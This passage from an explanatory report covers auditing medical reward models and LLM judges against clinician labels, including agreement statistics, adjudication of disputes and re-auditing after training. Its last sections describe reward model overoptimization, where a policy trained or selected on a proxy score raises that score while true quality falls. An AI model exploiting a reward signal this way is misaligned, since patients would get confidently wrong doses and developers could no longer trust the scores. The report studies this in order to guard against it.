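Sensitivity is the share of right cases that the judge calls right, and specificity is the share of wrong cases that it calls wrong. In the example they are 0.9625 and 0.60, so the estimate is (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.5625, or 82 percent. The correction remains valid if the hospital has a different share of right cases, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

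That assumption can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In these tests, reusing one model's correction for the other could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Finding out whether a correction carries over requires a few labels for each model.

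### Comparing the model with the experts

The 20 percent of pairs on which the reward model and a clinician disagree aren't all the reward model's mistakes. Suppose two clinicians label every pair and agree on 85 percent. A reward model that agrees with each of them on 80 percent is only 5 points below the rate at which they agree with each other. Its highest possible average agreement with the two clinicians is 92.5 percent, though, by the same calculation as for HealthBench.

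*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 9,217 physician scores of answers to clinical questions. The table shows how well physicians agreed with each other and with the best of three proprietary judges.

| Clinical task | Physicians with each other | Best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM case conferences (diagnosis) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
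| NEJM Healer (clinical reasoning) | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Grey Matters (treatment decisions) | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Agreement of 84 percent would be higher than physicians' agreement with each other on NEJM Healer, but 11 points lower than it on treatment decisions. Choosing the best judge for each task also overstates how well the judges agree with physicians. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians only 30 and 28 percent of the time. Training a smaller judge on 93 scored answers to just two of the landmark cases raised its agreement on that task from 46 to 61 percent.

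Raw agreement can also look high because nearly all the labels are the same. If two physicians each call 95 percent of answers safe, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be only 0.16 even when observed agreement is 92 percent. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports this pattern of high agreement and low kappa for two models whose answers physicians mostly judged incorrect.

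A judge can also catch up with experts because the experts agree less with each other. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of AI-written clinical notes. In the first four experiments, the median rank correlation was 0.47–0.57 between clinicians and 0.34–0.44 between clinicians and the model's rubrics. In the last three, the correlation between clinicians fell to 0.38–0.43, while the correlation between clinicians and the rubrics was 0.42–0.46. The notes had become harder to rank because they had improved so much that most scores were near the maximum. The model's rubrics also improved, so the lower agreement between clinicians explains only part of the change.

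Developers should make these comparisons separately for each criterion, because a judge may reliably recognize a complete answer and still miss an unsafe treatment. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

### Adjudicating real disputes

Audits often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose three clinicians label each of the 300 pairs and split two to one on 60 of them. The reward model's overall score is again 80 percent, but it matches 210 of the 240 unanimous verdicts (87.5 percent) and only 30 of the 60 majority verdicts, which is no better than chance.

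The 60 split pairs need a second review, because one clinician may have misread the dose, or each may have assumed a different age for the patient. An adjudicator can ask them for their reasons, correct the error or add the missing fact, and have them judge the pair again. If they still disagree, for example about whether a frail patient should have surgery, the developer should record the pair as disputed and report disputed pairs separately.

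For dangerous errors, a single objection should trigger adjudication. If one clinician notices a drug interaction that the other two missed, a majority vote will record the answer as safe. In the comparisons for *ClinConsensus*, the answers physicians found hardest to agree on often seemed broadly plausible but omitted emergency thresholds or limits on medication.

It is hard to predict which cases will need a second opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreements in HealthBench from features such as the length and wording of the answer, but reached an AUROC of only 0.58. A method based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. More than one expert should therefore label each case in at least a random subset of any audit.

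### Repeating the audit after training

An audit of a reward model can become out of date as soon as the developer uses the model for training. Suppose 1 percent of a policy's answers contain a confidently stated wrong dose, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. In a random sample of 300 answers, clinicians would find about three. If the policy then writes 16 answers to each question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the share with a wrong dose becomes:

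1 − 0.99^16 = 15 percent

Selection has made the reward model's rare mistake common, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, as it did on OpenAI's over-optimized Reddit summaries.

Researchers often study this overoptimization by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the gold model labels data for a smaller proxy, which then trains the policy. As training goes on, the proxy's score almost always rises, while the gold score rises at first and can then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates how much it helps to collect new labels and retrain the reward model along the way:

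gold score = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, k is the number of rounds of labeling and training, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score with one round peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, then falls to 0.8 at d = 10. With four rounds, the gold score at d = 10 would be 6.3. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

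*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed when each new reward model trained on the labels from all rounds so far and the policy restarted from its original version. The benefit shrank in later rounds, and the scores still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. A gold model supplied these labels, so the experiments don't show how clinicians would judge the final answers.

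A developer should therefore audit again with answers from the trained policy, including some that the reward model scored especially high. The high-scoring answers need their own stratum and weights because they aren't a random sample. The clinicians shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. If the audit uses an LLM judge, the developer must also remeasure the judge's average error, since Fiedler found that a judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

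The second audit may need to be larger than the first. If agreement with clinicians falls from 80 to 76 percent between two separate samples of 300, the margin of error on the difference is 6.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Each audit would need about 820 labels for the interval around a 4-point fall to exclude zero, or about 500 with a judge as good as the one in the example.
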